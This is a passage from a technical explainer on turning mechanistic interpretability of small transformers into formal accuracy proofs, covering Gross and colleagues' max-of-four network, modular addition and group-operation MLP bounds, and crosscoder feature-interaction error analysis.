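Gross and colleagues trained small attention-only transformers in the standard way, without special architectures or training penalties. They then worked out how the weights solve the task and turned that explanation into proofs. They picked the simplest setting they could to find out whether anyone could reason formally about a trained network with less work than brute force.

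Others have since applied the method to harder tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it on networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, and found that a better explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) dealt with the multi-layer perceptron, which the four-number network lacks. The networks are still small, and according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proof and verification techniques remain hard to scale to modern transformers. One bottleneck is that someone has had to write a proof by hand for each network and task, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* points out.

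### The network and its three paths

The network has seven matrices. The embedding E turns each of the 64 tokens into a vector of 32 numbers, and P adds a vector for each of the four positions. The attention layer uses four 32-by-32 matrices, Q, K, V and O. Finally, U converts a vector into 64 output scores. In that order, the number of weights is

2,048 + 128 + 4 × 1,024 + 2,048 = 8,320.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of the transformer from different random starting points. Each copy trained on 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3% of the 16.8 million possible ones, and took less than an hour to train on one processor.

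Without a multi-layer perceptron, the network's output is a sum of parts that one can study separately. Three products of the matrices contain nearly everything that matters:

A = E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ / √32 (attention)

C = E V O U (copying)

D = E U (direct path)

The superscript T means a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Each product is a 64-by-64 table with an entry for every pair of tokens. These formulas include an average position vector in E. The remaining effects of position go into two much smaller tables, which the next formulas leave out.

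The network gives its answer at the last position, so the last token, q, has a special role. For a sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ with t₄ = q, the attention weight on token i is

wᵢ = exp(A[q, tᵢ]) / (exp(A[q, t₁]) + … + exp(A[q, t₄])),

and the score for each possible answer y is

score(y) = w₁C[t₁, y] + … + w₄C[t₄, y] + D[q, y].

The softmax function computes the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The attention table determines how much each token counts, and the copying table determines which answers that token makes more likely. The direct path adds a contribution from q that bypasses the attention layer.

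Gross and colleagues interpreted one network in detail, then used summary statistics to confirm that the other 150 work the same way. In the attention table, the entry rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the token being attended to. Since softmax uses exponentials, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. For example, 50 gets 77% of the attention it shares with 49, and 99.8% of the attention it shares with 45. The identity of q and the positions of the tokens have little effect. Setting the position part of the attention to zero changes the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

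The copying table has its largest entries on the diagonal, so a token mostly raises its own score as the answer. Off-diagonal entries are about 22 lower on average. This pattern fails for tokens below about 7, but that matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. Entries in the direct table are only around 2.5, so they contribute little. The network therefore finds the largest number by attending most to it and copying it.

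### From every sequence to triples

Suppose the largest number in a sequence is m. The network is right if every wrong answer y has a lower score than m. Each token t pushes the difference between the two scores up or down by

v(t) = C[t, y] − C[t, m],

and the attention layer contributes the average of these values, weighted by attention. The direct path adds an amount that depends only on q, m and y. A positive total for any y means a mistake.

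A weighted average is never higher than the highest value in it, so the simplest worst-case assumption is that all the attention goes to the most harmful token. This assumption is valid but guarantees only 0% accuracy, because a network that puts no attention on the largest number can't copy it. A useful proof has to consider each token's value together with the attention it receives.

In the sequence 38, 39, 40, 40, suppose each 40 has attention 1 and value −20, the 39 has attention 0.3 and value 10, and the 38 has attention 0.1 and value 15. These attentions and values are made up but realistic in size. The table compares this sequence with two simpler ones.

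| Sequence | Attention × value, summed | Attention, summed | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 38, 40, 40 | −40 + 3 = −37 | 2.2 | −16.8 |
| 38, 39, 40, 40 | −40 + 1.5 + 3 = −35.5 | 2.4 | −14.8 |
| 39, 39, 40, 40 | −40 + 6 = −34 | 2.6 | −13.1 |

For the mixed sequence, the sum −35.5 is halfway between −37 and −34, and 2.4 is halfway between 2.2 and 2.6. A fraction built from such midpoints always lies between the other two fractions, so if the network is right on both simpler sequences, it must also be right on the mixed one. The 39 does more harm than the 38, despite its lower value, because it gets more attention.

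Gross and colleagues call this property the convexity of softmax. It still holds if some positions receive more attention than others, because the mixed sums are then weighted averages of the simpler ones instead of exact midpoints. Applying it repeatedly covers sequences with any number of different tokens, so it is enough to check what the paper calls pure sequences. These contain the largest number m, the last token q and at most one other token t, which may appear several times.

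Position slightly affects attention, so the proof must also account for the order of the tokens. For each pure sequence, it checks two arrangements, one with the copies of t in the positions that attract the most attention and one with them in the positions that attract the least. A theorem in the paper shows that every other order falls between these two. For the effect of position on copying, the proof assumes that all the attention goes to the worst position, which weakens the bound only slightly because the effect is so small.

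A case is then a choice of m, q, t and the number of copies of t. For four numbers there are 178,816 cases, about one for every 94 sequences. In general the number of cases grows like v³k instead of vᵏ.

The proof turns the checks into an accuracy by counting the sequences they cover. Take m = 50 and q = 20, with one 50 and two smaller numbers in the other three positions. The 50 can go in any of the three. If all 50 smaller tokens pass their checks, those 50 cases prove that the network is right on all 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences. If three of the tokens fail, the proof can count only 3 × 47² = 6,627. It leaves out the other 873 even though the network may get many of them right, which is one reason the proved accuracy is lower than the true one.

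This proof establishes an accuracy of about 95% in roughly 2²⁵ operations. That is fewer than 200 operations per case, compared with about 33,000 for a forward pass. Most of this second reduction comes from computing the tables once and looking up entries as needed. The proved accuracy varies little between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, even though Gross and colleagues had studied only one of them closely.

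This proof requires very little understanding of the network. According to Topos Institute's slides, its only insight is that there is a single token worth attending to. It doesn't assume that attention rises steadily with the size of the number, or that the copying table is nearly diagonal, because a checker looks up the entries directly. The convexity theorem holds for any weights in a one-layer, attention-only transformer. Knowledge of the task and the mechanism informs the choice of groups. All sequences with the same largest number have the same right answer, and if the network attends mostly to that number, the other tokens matter only because they could draw attention away from it. The bound would still be valid for a network that worked differently, but it would probably be poor.

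### From triples to pairs

A shorter proof has to avoid going through every combination of m, q and t, because there are up to 64³ = 262,144 of them, compared with only 4,096 pairs. Gross and colleagues built 100 proof strategies that handle at most two tokens at a time, by combining ten ways of bounding the attention error, five ways of handling the direct path and two variants of another step.

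All of these strategies avoid going through the values of t one by one. For given m and q, the proof uses an invented token that combines the highest attention of any permitted small number with the most harmful values of any of them. In the earlier example, this token would have the 39's attention of 0.3 and the 38's value of 15. Two copies of it give (−40 + 9) / 2.6, or about −11.9. This is worse than the result for either real token but still negative, so one check covers both. A running record of the highest attention and the most harmful values among the small tokens makes these numbers quick to look up.

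This is an example of pessimising, or replacing a detail the proof doesn't track with its worst possible value. It works well if all the permitted tokens are harmless. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, full attention to the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead, while full attention to a smaller number can put a wrong answer about 43 points ahead. A number that is one less than the largest gets about a third as much attention, so it could contribute about 13 points to the wrong answer, enough to overturn the lead. The contribution is about 1.1 points for a number three less than the largest, and about 0.3 for a number four less.

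The proof therefore sets a minimum gap g, covers only sequences in which every number other than the largest is at least g below it, and counts the rest as wrong. The gap can vary with m, q and the number of smaller tokens, and is usually between 1 and 5. Using a gap of 3 throughout would exclude about 12% of all sequences, and a gap of 5 about 23%. A simple search for the best gaps takes longer than brute force, but checking the proof requires only the finished list of gaps.

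With four numbers, about 6,300 cases remain. Each must also avoid terms that depend on three tokens together. For instance, the direct path's effect on the difference between answers y and m depends on q, y and m. The proof replaces this effect with the difference between the largest and smallest entries in row q of the direct table, which is a valid limit for every m and y.

### Keeping separated terms consistent

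Separating terms can lose a lot of information. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where a positive sum means the network is right. Checking every combination of x, y and z would take too many steps, so the proof minimizes f and g separately.

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x, y), depending on x | 10 or 11 | 0 or 1 |
| g(y, z), depending on z | −9 or −8 | 1 or 2 |
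| Average of f over x | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The true minimum is 1 for either value of y. Adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 9 = −9, because it uses y = 2 for f but y = 1 for g. The bound is valid but proves nothing about whether the network is right.

Gross and colleagues' "mean+diff trick" moves the average of f into g. The lowest value of that average plus g is 1.5, since 10.5 − 9 and 0.5 + 1 both equal 1.5. Since f falls at most 0.5 below its average, the new bound is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. This is the true minimum here, and no step involved more than two variables. The trick helps when a term varies strongly with the shared variable and only slightly with the other one. The bound is always valid, but when the terms don't vary this way, it can be looser than the bound from simple separation.

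This step relies on interpretability to identify which terms barely vary. In the four-number networks, the trick raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%, while the number of operations, rounded to the nearest power of two, stays the same.

### Bounding tables without computing them

Even a proof that uses only pairs of tokens requires computing the tables first. Multiplying a 64-by-32 matrix by a 32-by-64 matrix takes 64 × 64 × 32 = 131,072 multiplications, nearly 16 times the number of weights. With a larger vocabulary, this step would account for most of the computation.

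A singular value decomposition expresses a table as a sum of layers, ordered by size, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. In the attention table, the largest layer is on average about 620 times the size of the next. Its column is almost constant and its row rises with the number attended to, so larger numbers get more attention. This layer takes only 128 numbers to describe and is a good substitute for the full table of 4,096 entries.

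The proof still has to bound whatever the approximation leaves out. For a product of two matrices X and Y, two entries in row r can differ by at most

Σₖ |X[r, k]| × (largest entry in row k of Y − smallest entry in row k of Y).

A checker can compute this without multiplying X by Y. If the proof bounds the leftovers on the direct path using only their largest singular value, it shows that the network is right on about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Using the formula above instead raises the proved accuracy to 63.3%.

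Gross and colleagues also used the formula repeatedly to avoid multiplying out any of the four matrices behind the leftover attention. This reduces the attention part to about v × d steps, comparable to the number of weights, but the accuracy they could prove falls to about 32% because the worst-case errors compound from one matrix to the next.

### How close the proofs come to the size of the model

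The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with v for the vocabulary, k for the input length and d for the vector length.

| Proof | Growth in operations | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Triples | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Pairs | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Pairs, without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
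| Pairs, attention approximated | v²k² + v²d + vd² | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Pairs, attention and direct path approximated | v²k² + v²d + vd² + vd | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| Pairs, attention never multiplied out | v²k² + v²d + vd | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |
| Pairs, neither attention nor direct path multiplied out | v²k² + v²d + vd | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The pair proofs take about two million operations, or 250 per weight. The same number of operations would allow about 63 forward passes, enough to prove an accuracy of only 0.0004% by brute force. The triple proof takes about 4,000 operations per weight. Brute force takes about 17 billion per weight by the paper's count, so all of these proofs are far closer to the size of the model than to brute force.

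The last four rows of the table show slower growth for individual parts of the computation but hardly change the total for this network. With v = 64 and d = 32, replacing v²d by vd² halves that part at best, and the extra checks cancel the saving. The saving would matter for a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

The computation these proofs require still grows faster with vocabulary size than it would for a model-sized proof. The embedding and output matrices contain 2vd weights between them. Gross and colleagues reduced the computation for the attention and direct parts to this scale, but not for the copying table, whose v²d term remains in every row listed after the triple proof. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that term would be 25,000 times the number of weights in the two matrices.

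The copying table is harder to verify because it can't have the attention table's simple form, one column times one row. In a table of that form, all the rows are multiples of each other, so their largest entries fall in at most two columns. Copying needs the largest entry to be in a different column for every token. The networks do this for most of the 64 tokens with vectors of only 32 numbers. Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to verify it without computing the whole table, which they attribute partly to not understanding how the copying works.

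Going through the pairs also takes v²k² steps, which is about 65,000 for this network, or eight times the number of weights. A better treatment of copying therefore wouldn't by itself make the proof proportional to the size of the model.

### Better explanations and tighter bounds

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting its unexplained dimensions, the ones it lets an adversary choose. To count them, they divide the computation into parts whose structure the proof uses and parts it treats as black boxes, or arbitrary functions. A black box that assigns two numbers to each of 64 tokens has 128 unexplained dimensions, because specifying it takes 128 numbers.

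The triple proof uses the formula that combines the tables but treats their entries as arbitrary. The three large tables and the two small ones for position contain

3 × 4,096 + 2 × 256 = 12,800

numbers, which is 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. Splitting the network into its paths therefore removes nearly all of the 2³⁰ dimensions that brute force leaves unexplained, before anyone has looked at what the weights contain.

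Across the strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, a correlation Gross and colleagues call suggestive. The correlation is partly automatic, because a proof has to examine whatever it leaves unexplained, which makes it longer. The number of unexplained dimensions also depends on how someone chooses to divide the network into parts.

More direct evidence comes from holding the strategy fixed and comparing networks. Some proofs treat the attention table as a single layer, which is more accurate for some networks than for others. The ratio between the sizes of the first and second layers measures how accurate this is. For the strategy with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in this ratio goes with an increase of about 2 percentage points in the share of the true accuracy that the proof recovers. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in this share between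 networks. The effect is modest, and it occurs because a better approximation leaves a smaller error for the proof to bound.

Across all the strategies together, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. People use more understanding to write shorter proofs, and shorter proofs discard more detail. The comparison between the triple and pair proofs therefore shows that the explanation was too incomplete to make up for a sixteenfold cut in operations, not that understanding worsens bounds.

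Replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly changes the bound, which confirms that the direct path barely depends on q. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about these networks.

### The exponent that determines the cost

The largest saving comes from reducing the number of tokens that a proof has to consider together. If every check involves at most r tokens jointly, and each check takes s operations, the cost is roughly

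s × vʳ instead of s × vᵏ.

The number r is the interaction order of the proof. For this network, brute force has r = 4, and the shorter proofs have r = 3 and r = 2. The term s can depend on the input length and the vector length, but not exponentially. The formula assumes that the same check works for all positions, which is nearly true for this network. If every set of r positions needed its own checks, the formula would also have to be multiplied by the number of such sets. Twenty positions contain 1,140 triples, which is small compared with 64¹⁷, the factor by which v²⁰ exceeds v³.

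The number of cases no longer grows exponentially with the input length k. For twenty numbers, the triple proof requires checking about 1.6 million cases instead of all 1.3 × 10³⁶ sequences, and it still proves an average accuracy of about 88%.

The interaction order is low if a proof can cover the tokens' effects a few at a time, even when every token affects the answer. All four numbers influence the attention weights, and changing any of them can change the right answer. The card-number network also has a low interaction order if the running total counts as one item, because each check in that proof combined one total with one new digit.

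The size of the vocabulary determines how low the order has to be. With 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 × 10⁹ pairs, fewer than the weights in a ten-billion-weight model, so checks on pairs could fit into a proof of roughly the model's size if each took little computation. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ triples, or 12,500 for every weight. A large computer could still run that many checks, but the proof would be much larger than the model.

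A proof about the four-number network can consider just pairs and triples of tokens because the network's distractions don't reinforce each other. If neither 38 nor 39 can make the network fail when it is the only distraction, no mixture of them can. A network with a unit that responds only when both numbers are present could be right on 38, 38, 40, 40 and on 39, 39, 40, 40 but wrong on 38, 39, 40, 40. A proof for such a network would have to check both numbers together with the largest number and the last token, which is brute force for inputs of length four.

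## Proofs through nonlinear layers: symmetry and interacting features

In most transformers, the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) contain units that can respond to such combinations. An MLP layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) to each sum, and then computes weighted sums of the results. Each intermediate sum, together with the function applied to it, is a neuron. Gross told Filan that these nonlinear steps seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress.

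Without nonlinear steps, successive layers merge into one. Multiplying ten 100-by-100 matrices gives a single matrix of 10,000 numbers, and a proof about the product needs only those numbers. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes*, a ReLU after each step prevents this, so all 100,000 numbers still matter.

A neuron behaves linearly as long as its sum stays on one side of zero, so a proof can split the inputs by the sign of that sum. But a layer of 512 neurons has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations of signs, and each later layer can split every one of them again. Only some combinations occur in practice, but a proof that handles them one by one may need as many cases as there are inputs. Gross agreed with Filan's suggestion that the work then becomes equivalent to running all the forward passes. A proof can avoid the splitting by letting each neuron take any value within a range,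 but this weakens the bound at every layer.

### Neurons as boxes under a curve

*Modular addition without black-boxes* avoids the splitting for networks that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The networks are one-layer transformers with 512 neurons and fixed attention that weights both numbers equally, and they have only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. Researchers already knew how such networks represent numbers, but had established what the MLP does only by running every input through it.

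The network places each number a on a circle at the angle ka, where k is a multiple of 2π/59. It uses a handful of these multiples, called frequencies. The network the paper examines most closely uses 12, 18, 21 and 22. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2. The MLP has to double this angle to k(a + b) so that the last layer can compare it with the angle kc of each possible answer c. The score for c is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

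Most neurons respond almost entirely to one frequency, and each has its own phase, φ. Up to a scale factor, the neuron computes ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)], and its effect on the score for c varies as cos(kc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

Summing over the neurons is therefore a way of estimating the area under a curve. Each neuron acts as a box. The curve's value at φ gives the height of the box, and the neuron's weights give its width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over a full turn, from −π to π:

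∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The result depends on the three numbers only through a + b − c. Substituting θ = φ + k(a + b)/2 turns the first factor into ReLU(cos θ), which no longer contains a or b, and the second into cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). The limits of the integral shift too, but they still span a full turn, so its value stays the same. One calculation therefore covers all 59³ = 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a possible answer.

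A real network has a limited number of neurons, so the proof must bound the gap between the boxes and the curve. The paper splits ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The first part is linear and easy to compress, so the bound deals with the second. The slope of the remaining curve is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At any point x in a box, the curve therefore differs from the height of the box by at most 2|x − φ|, and the total error is at most

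Σᵢ 2 ∫ |x − φᵢ| dx,

where each integral runs over the width of box i. This takes a few operations per neuron and doesn't involve any particular input. A further term covers the small differences between each output phase and twice the input phase.

Running an MLP with d_mlp neurons and input vectors of length d_model on n inputs takes about n × d_mlp × d_model operations. Here that is 3,481 × 512 × 128, or 228 million. The paper's target replaces this product with a sum, d_mlp × d_model + n, or about 69,000. Computing the error bound itself takes only about d_mlp + 59 steps.

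The table shows the errors as a share of the integral's average size. A bound with an error of 100% would be useless, because replacing the integral with zero would be just as accurate.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every input | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound on the error | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The bounds are about ten to sixteen times the actual errors, partly because the proof adds up the worst possible error in every box, while the actual overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. The phases are also unevenly spaced, and because the proof lays the boxes side by side, a box can end up some distance from the phase at which its neuron measures the curve. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. If the same number of neurons, about 116, had equal boxes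 centred on their phases, the boxes would contribute at most about 20% to the bound instead of more than half. A better proof would account for how densely the boxes cover each stretch of the curve and let nearby errors offset each other, but the researchers don't know how to compute this efficiently.

The pattern also appears in other networks. Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons. The actual errors were below 0.1 in 82% of the cases examined in those 100 networks, and the median bound for these low-error cases was 47% of the integral's size.

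The bound does not prove the network's accuracy, because it covers only the main part of the MLP's computation and leaves out smaller terms, some of which matter. The farther apart two points on a circle are, the closer their average lies to the centre, and this multiplies the score by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. For some pairs this factor is almost zero, so the right answer scores barely higher than the wrong ones. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which compensates for this. A complete proof would have to include these effects and check, with little computation, that all the weights have the claimed form. The paper leaves both for future work and describes the approach as highly labour-intensive.

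### An idealised network and its distance from the real one

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* does give proofs of accuracy, using symmetry in a different way. Its main networks take two permutations x and y, which are ways of rearranging five objects, and have to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Each network has one hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a weight for each of the 120 possible answers.

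In the paper's explanation, the network represents permutations by how they move a small set of points. The simplest set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and each permutation rearranges them. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. Changing x or y changes what each neuron computes, but the sum over all pairs still contains the same terms in a different order. This reordering plays the same role as moving the starting angle in the integral. If a network matched the explanation exactly, the margin between the right answer and the next-highest one would be the same on all 14,400 inputs, and one forward pass would be enough to find it.

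Trained networks match it only approximately, so the proof compares the real network with an idealised one:

1. The checker takes a list of labels that assigns each neuron to a pair of points. It confirms that the points have the required symmetry and builds the idealised weights from them.
2. It runs the idealised network once to find the margin, M.
3. For every pair x, y, it computes a limit L(x, y) on how much of this margin the real network could lose.
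4. The proved accuracy is the share of inputs for which M is greater than L(x, y).

The labels come from studying the network and could be wrong. Wrong labels can make the bound worse but can't make it false.

Most of the computation is in the third step. For each input, the checker computes the hidden layers of both networks and measures the distance between them. It multiplies this distance by a limit on how much the output weights can amplify it, then adds a term for the difference between the two networks' output weights. This avoids computing 120 scores for each input, so the proof takes on the order of m × 120² steps, while brute force takes m × 120³. The measured saving was much smaller than a factor of 120, since the proof took 0.75 seconds and brute force took 2.20. The proof still goes through every input. A coarser limit that treats x and y separately would take only about m ×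 120 steps, roughly the number of weights, but the results use the finer one.

Across 100 trained networks, all with a true accuracy of essentially 100%, the average proved accuracy was 50.4%. About half the bounds were close to 100%, and most of the others were 0%. The bound was at least 95% for 45 networks. The researchers re-examined the networks with poor bounds and found that the explanation was wrong for 45 of the 100. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. In others, a vector that all the neurons in a group should share varied from neuron to neuron. With either fault, changing the input does more than reorder the terms. The average bound for the other 55 networks was 91.7%.

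The paper also built a proof from a rival explanation that Stander and colleagues had proposed for the same task. They had observed that each neuron responds in nearly the same way to all the permutations in certain groups, called cosets, so a checker could test one permutation per group. But this observation doesn't explain how the neurons' outputs combine, so the proof has to assume the worst case, and it gave a bound of 0% for every network.

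Earlier experiments had not exposed this gap. Stander and colleagues altered parts of their networks and found effects consistent with their explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* repeats these alterations on networks that add modulo 53, where the coset explanation can't apply because 53 is prime, so the numbers have no suitable subgroups. The effects went in the same direction. For example, flipping the sign of one input's weights reduced accuracy to zero on both tasks.

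A tight bound supports an explanation more strongly than a bound of 0% counts against one, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves many choices. The researchers acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about cosets may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

### Following features through a language model

Both studies depend on symmetries in the arithmetic of the task, which people had to find by hand. Ordinary text has nothing as regular. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a general procedure that starts from a trained crosscoder instead. For each token in a dataset, the crosscoder gives a short list of active features and their strengths, written as a vector u. It also has a decoder matrix Wₗ for each layer l, and Wₗu approximates the network's activations at that layer. If the approximation were perfect, a checker could go straight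 from the features to the final layer and skip the layers in between. Because it isn't, the proof has to bound the approximation error.

Let aₗ be the true activations at layer l, and let fₗ be the function that the layer computes, so that aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁). Suppose the proof has already shown that the error at the previous layer, ‖aₗ₋₁ − Wₗ₋₁u‖, is at most εₗ₋₁. Running layer l on the approximate activations gives fₗ(Wₗ₋₁u), which serves as a halfway point:

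‖aₗ − Wₗu‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(Wₗ₋₁u)‖ + ‖fₗ(Wₗ₋₁u) − Wₗu‖

The first term on the right is the error inherited from the previous layer. The layer's Lipschitz constant, Kₗ, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so this term is at most Kₗεₗ₋₁. The second term is the feature transition error, which is the new error that arises because the decoder doesn't exactly predict what the layer does to the features. Together they give

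εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + feature transition error.

The recursion starts by comparing the decoded features with the vectors for the actual tokens. At the last layer, the final error plus the loss that the features alone would give bounds the real model's loss.

Computing the feature transition error separately for every token would mean running every layer on every token, which saves nothing. The proof therefore follows features instead of tokens. It assigns each feature v an effect gᵥ(uᵥ) that depends only on that feature's own strength, and bounds the difference between the layer's true output and the sum of these separate effects:

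interaction error = ‖fₗ(Wₗ₋₁u) − Σᵥ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖

The error from treating features separately can be zero in a linear layer, but it usually isn't with ReLU. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −5, applying ReLU to each and adding the results gives 3, while applying it to their sum, −2, gives 0.

At each neuron, the proof keeps the feature with the largest contribution, called the dominant feature, and treats the others as errors. ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. If the contributions are 5, 1 and −0.5, dropping the last two therefore changes the neuron's output by at most 1.5. When feature i is dominant at neuron k, the interaction term for another feature j is

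I(i, j) = (size of neuron k's output weights) × |contribution of j to neuron k| / N,

where N is a scaling factor that makes layers comparable.

### Why the proof checks pairs of features

Filan asked Gross why the proof looks at pairs of features rather than single features or triples. Gross answered that a proof could follow each feature on its own and add up the errors, but it would have to treat every active feature as if it were the strongest. With 100 active features, each would have error terms from the other 99, as large as if those other features dominated. Pairs are the smallest groups that allow a comparison with the dominant feature.

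Checking a pair means following it through all the layers, which takes about as much work as one forward pass. With n features, the interactions therefore take about n² forward passes, however many tokens the dataset contains. The full length of the proof is roughly

T × [k log n + (v + k)dc] + n² × Λd²c + any remaining circuits.

Here T is the number of tokens in the dataset, k the number of features active on each token, v the size of the vocabulary, d the length of the network's vectors, Λ the number of layers, and c the compute needed to multiply two numbers. The first part covers the dataset and includes recording each token's active features, comparing them with the token's vector, and decoding them into scores for the whole vocabulary. The second part is the n² forward passes, each of which takes Λd²c compute. The last part is unknown because it stands for groups of features whose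 joint effect the pairs don't capture.

Running the model on the dataset takes about T × Λd²c operations. Whether the proof is shorter depends mostly on how n² compares with T.

As usual, the count excludes the work of finding the proof, which here includes running the model on all the data to train the crosscoder and list the active features. Mistakes in that list only make the error terms larger.

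### Training a crosscoder to have fewer interactions

A crosscoder can also be trained to reduce the interaction term. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tests this mainly on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple children's stories. In a standard crosscoder for this model, the dominant feature accounts for an average of 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Retraining the crosscoder with a penalty on all the other contributions raised this share to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reconstructed the model's activations. Stronger penalties raised the share to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error, and to 92% with about 25% more.

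The researchers tested whether the dominant features account for most of the model's performance by removing all the other features at each neuron and measuring how much performance remained. In the second layer, the dominant features alone kept 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The 63% figure comes from a milder penalty than the one that gave the 80% share. With the stronger penalty, the full reconstruction in the same layer recovered only half as much performance as it did with no penalty. Reconstruction also gets worse with depth, recovering more than 90% of performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

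The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction was similar across a family of models with 14 million to a billion weights. It was very different in a modular addition network, where reconstruction failed once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network needs both a sine and a cosine to represent an angle, and no penalty can change that. A proof that keeps only one feature per neuron would fail there, even though the neurons follow a simple formula.

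These results measure how large the interactions are on real data, but they don't yet give a proof of the length in the formula. In the experiments, the researchers chose the dominant feature separately for each token. A proof that avoids going through the tokens would need to choose it for many tokens at once. The researchers expect regularities in the data to make this possible, but they haven't shown it. Their error bound is non-vacuous for a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model.

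The proof also does not cover attention or layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers. Attention may suit this approach well. Before softmax, an attention score is the dot product of two vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits exactly into one term for each pair of features. In one example from the paper, one pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other. Bounding the output that attention computes from these scores remains an open problem.

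### Higher-order interactions

Some neurons may depend on three or more features at once. Going from pairs to triples makes a proof much longer. The 1,536 features in the TinyStories crosscoder form about 1.2 million pairs but 603 million triples. Gross told Filan that he plans to start with pairs, find where they give large errors, and use triples or quadruples only there.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to do this, using a method from game theory called the Shapley–Taylor interaction index. It divides a neuron's output into contributions from single features and from groups. For two features that contribute x₁ and x₂, the joint contribution is

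ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

With contributions of 3 and −5, this comes to −3, which is exactly the error from treating them separately. For larger groups, an exact calculation has to consider every subset of the active features. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number. The paper therefore proposes applying the method only to the few strongest features at a neuron and treating the rest as error. The penalty would help here.

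Keeping the groups small doesn't always make a problem easy, because the groups can overlap. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add up the outputs of separate small networks, each of which takes only part of the input. The problem is to find the smallest set of input values that, if held fixed, guarantees the model's prediction whatever the other values are. If each small network takes a single input value, the number of queries to a verification program grows in proportion to the number of input values. The paper proves that if each network can take several values, even a fixed number, the problem becomes as hard as for unrestricted networks. Under standard assumptions, solving it then takes exponentially many queries in the worst case.

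One input value can affect several small networks and must be the same in all of them. Taking the worst case of each network separately ignores this constraint, so the result is pessimistic. The mean+diff trick reduces the same loss in the four-number proofs. Refaeli and colleagues show that accepting this pessimism makes the search manageable, though the explanations may be larger than necessary. The search is also manageable without the pessimism if the interactions are sparse and have limited overlap.

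Their theorem is about finding the smallest explanation of a single prediction, so it doesn't determine how long a proof of accuracy must be. But someone writing a proof that adds up interactions between features has the same choice. They can bound each interaction separately and get a looser result, or track the features that the interactions share, which takes few extra checks only if the overlaps are limited.

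## How small unexplained errors make a short proof worthless

Even a good explanation of a network leaves something out. The attention table of the four-number network is roughly one column times one row, but nearly every entry differs slightly from that product. Gross and colleagues call these differences structureless noise, meaning small terms in the weights that follow no known pattern and barely affect what the network does. A proof still has to bound these terms, and Gross told Filan that essentially all the work in the existing proofs goes into error terms.

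### Typical errors and worst-case errors

Suppose a unit adds up 1,024 noise terms, each either 1 or −1 at random. Most of them cancel, so the sum typically has a size of about √1,024 = 32. A proof that uses only the size of each term must allow for the worst case, in which all the signs agree, so its bound on the error is 1,024, or 32 times the typical size.

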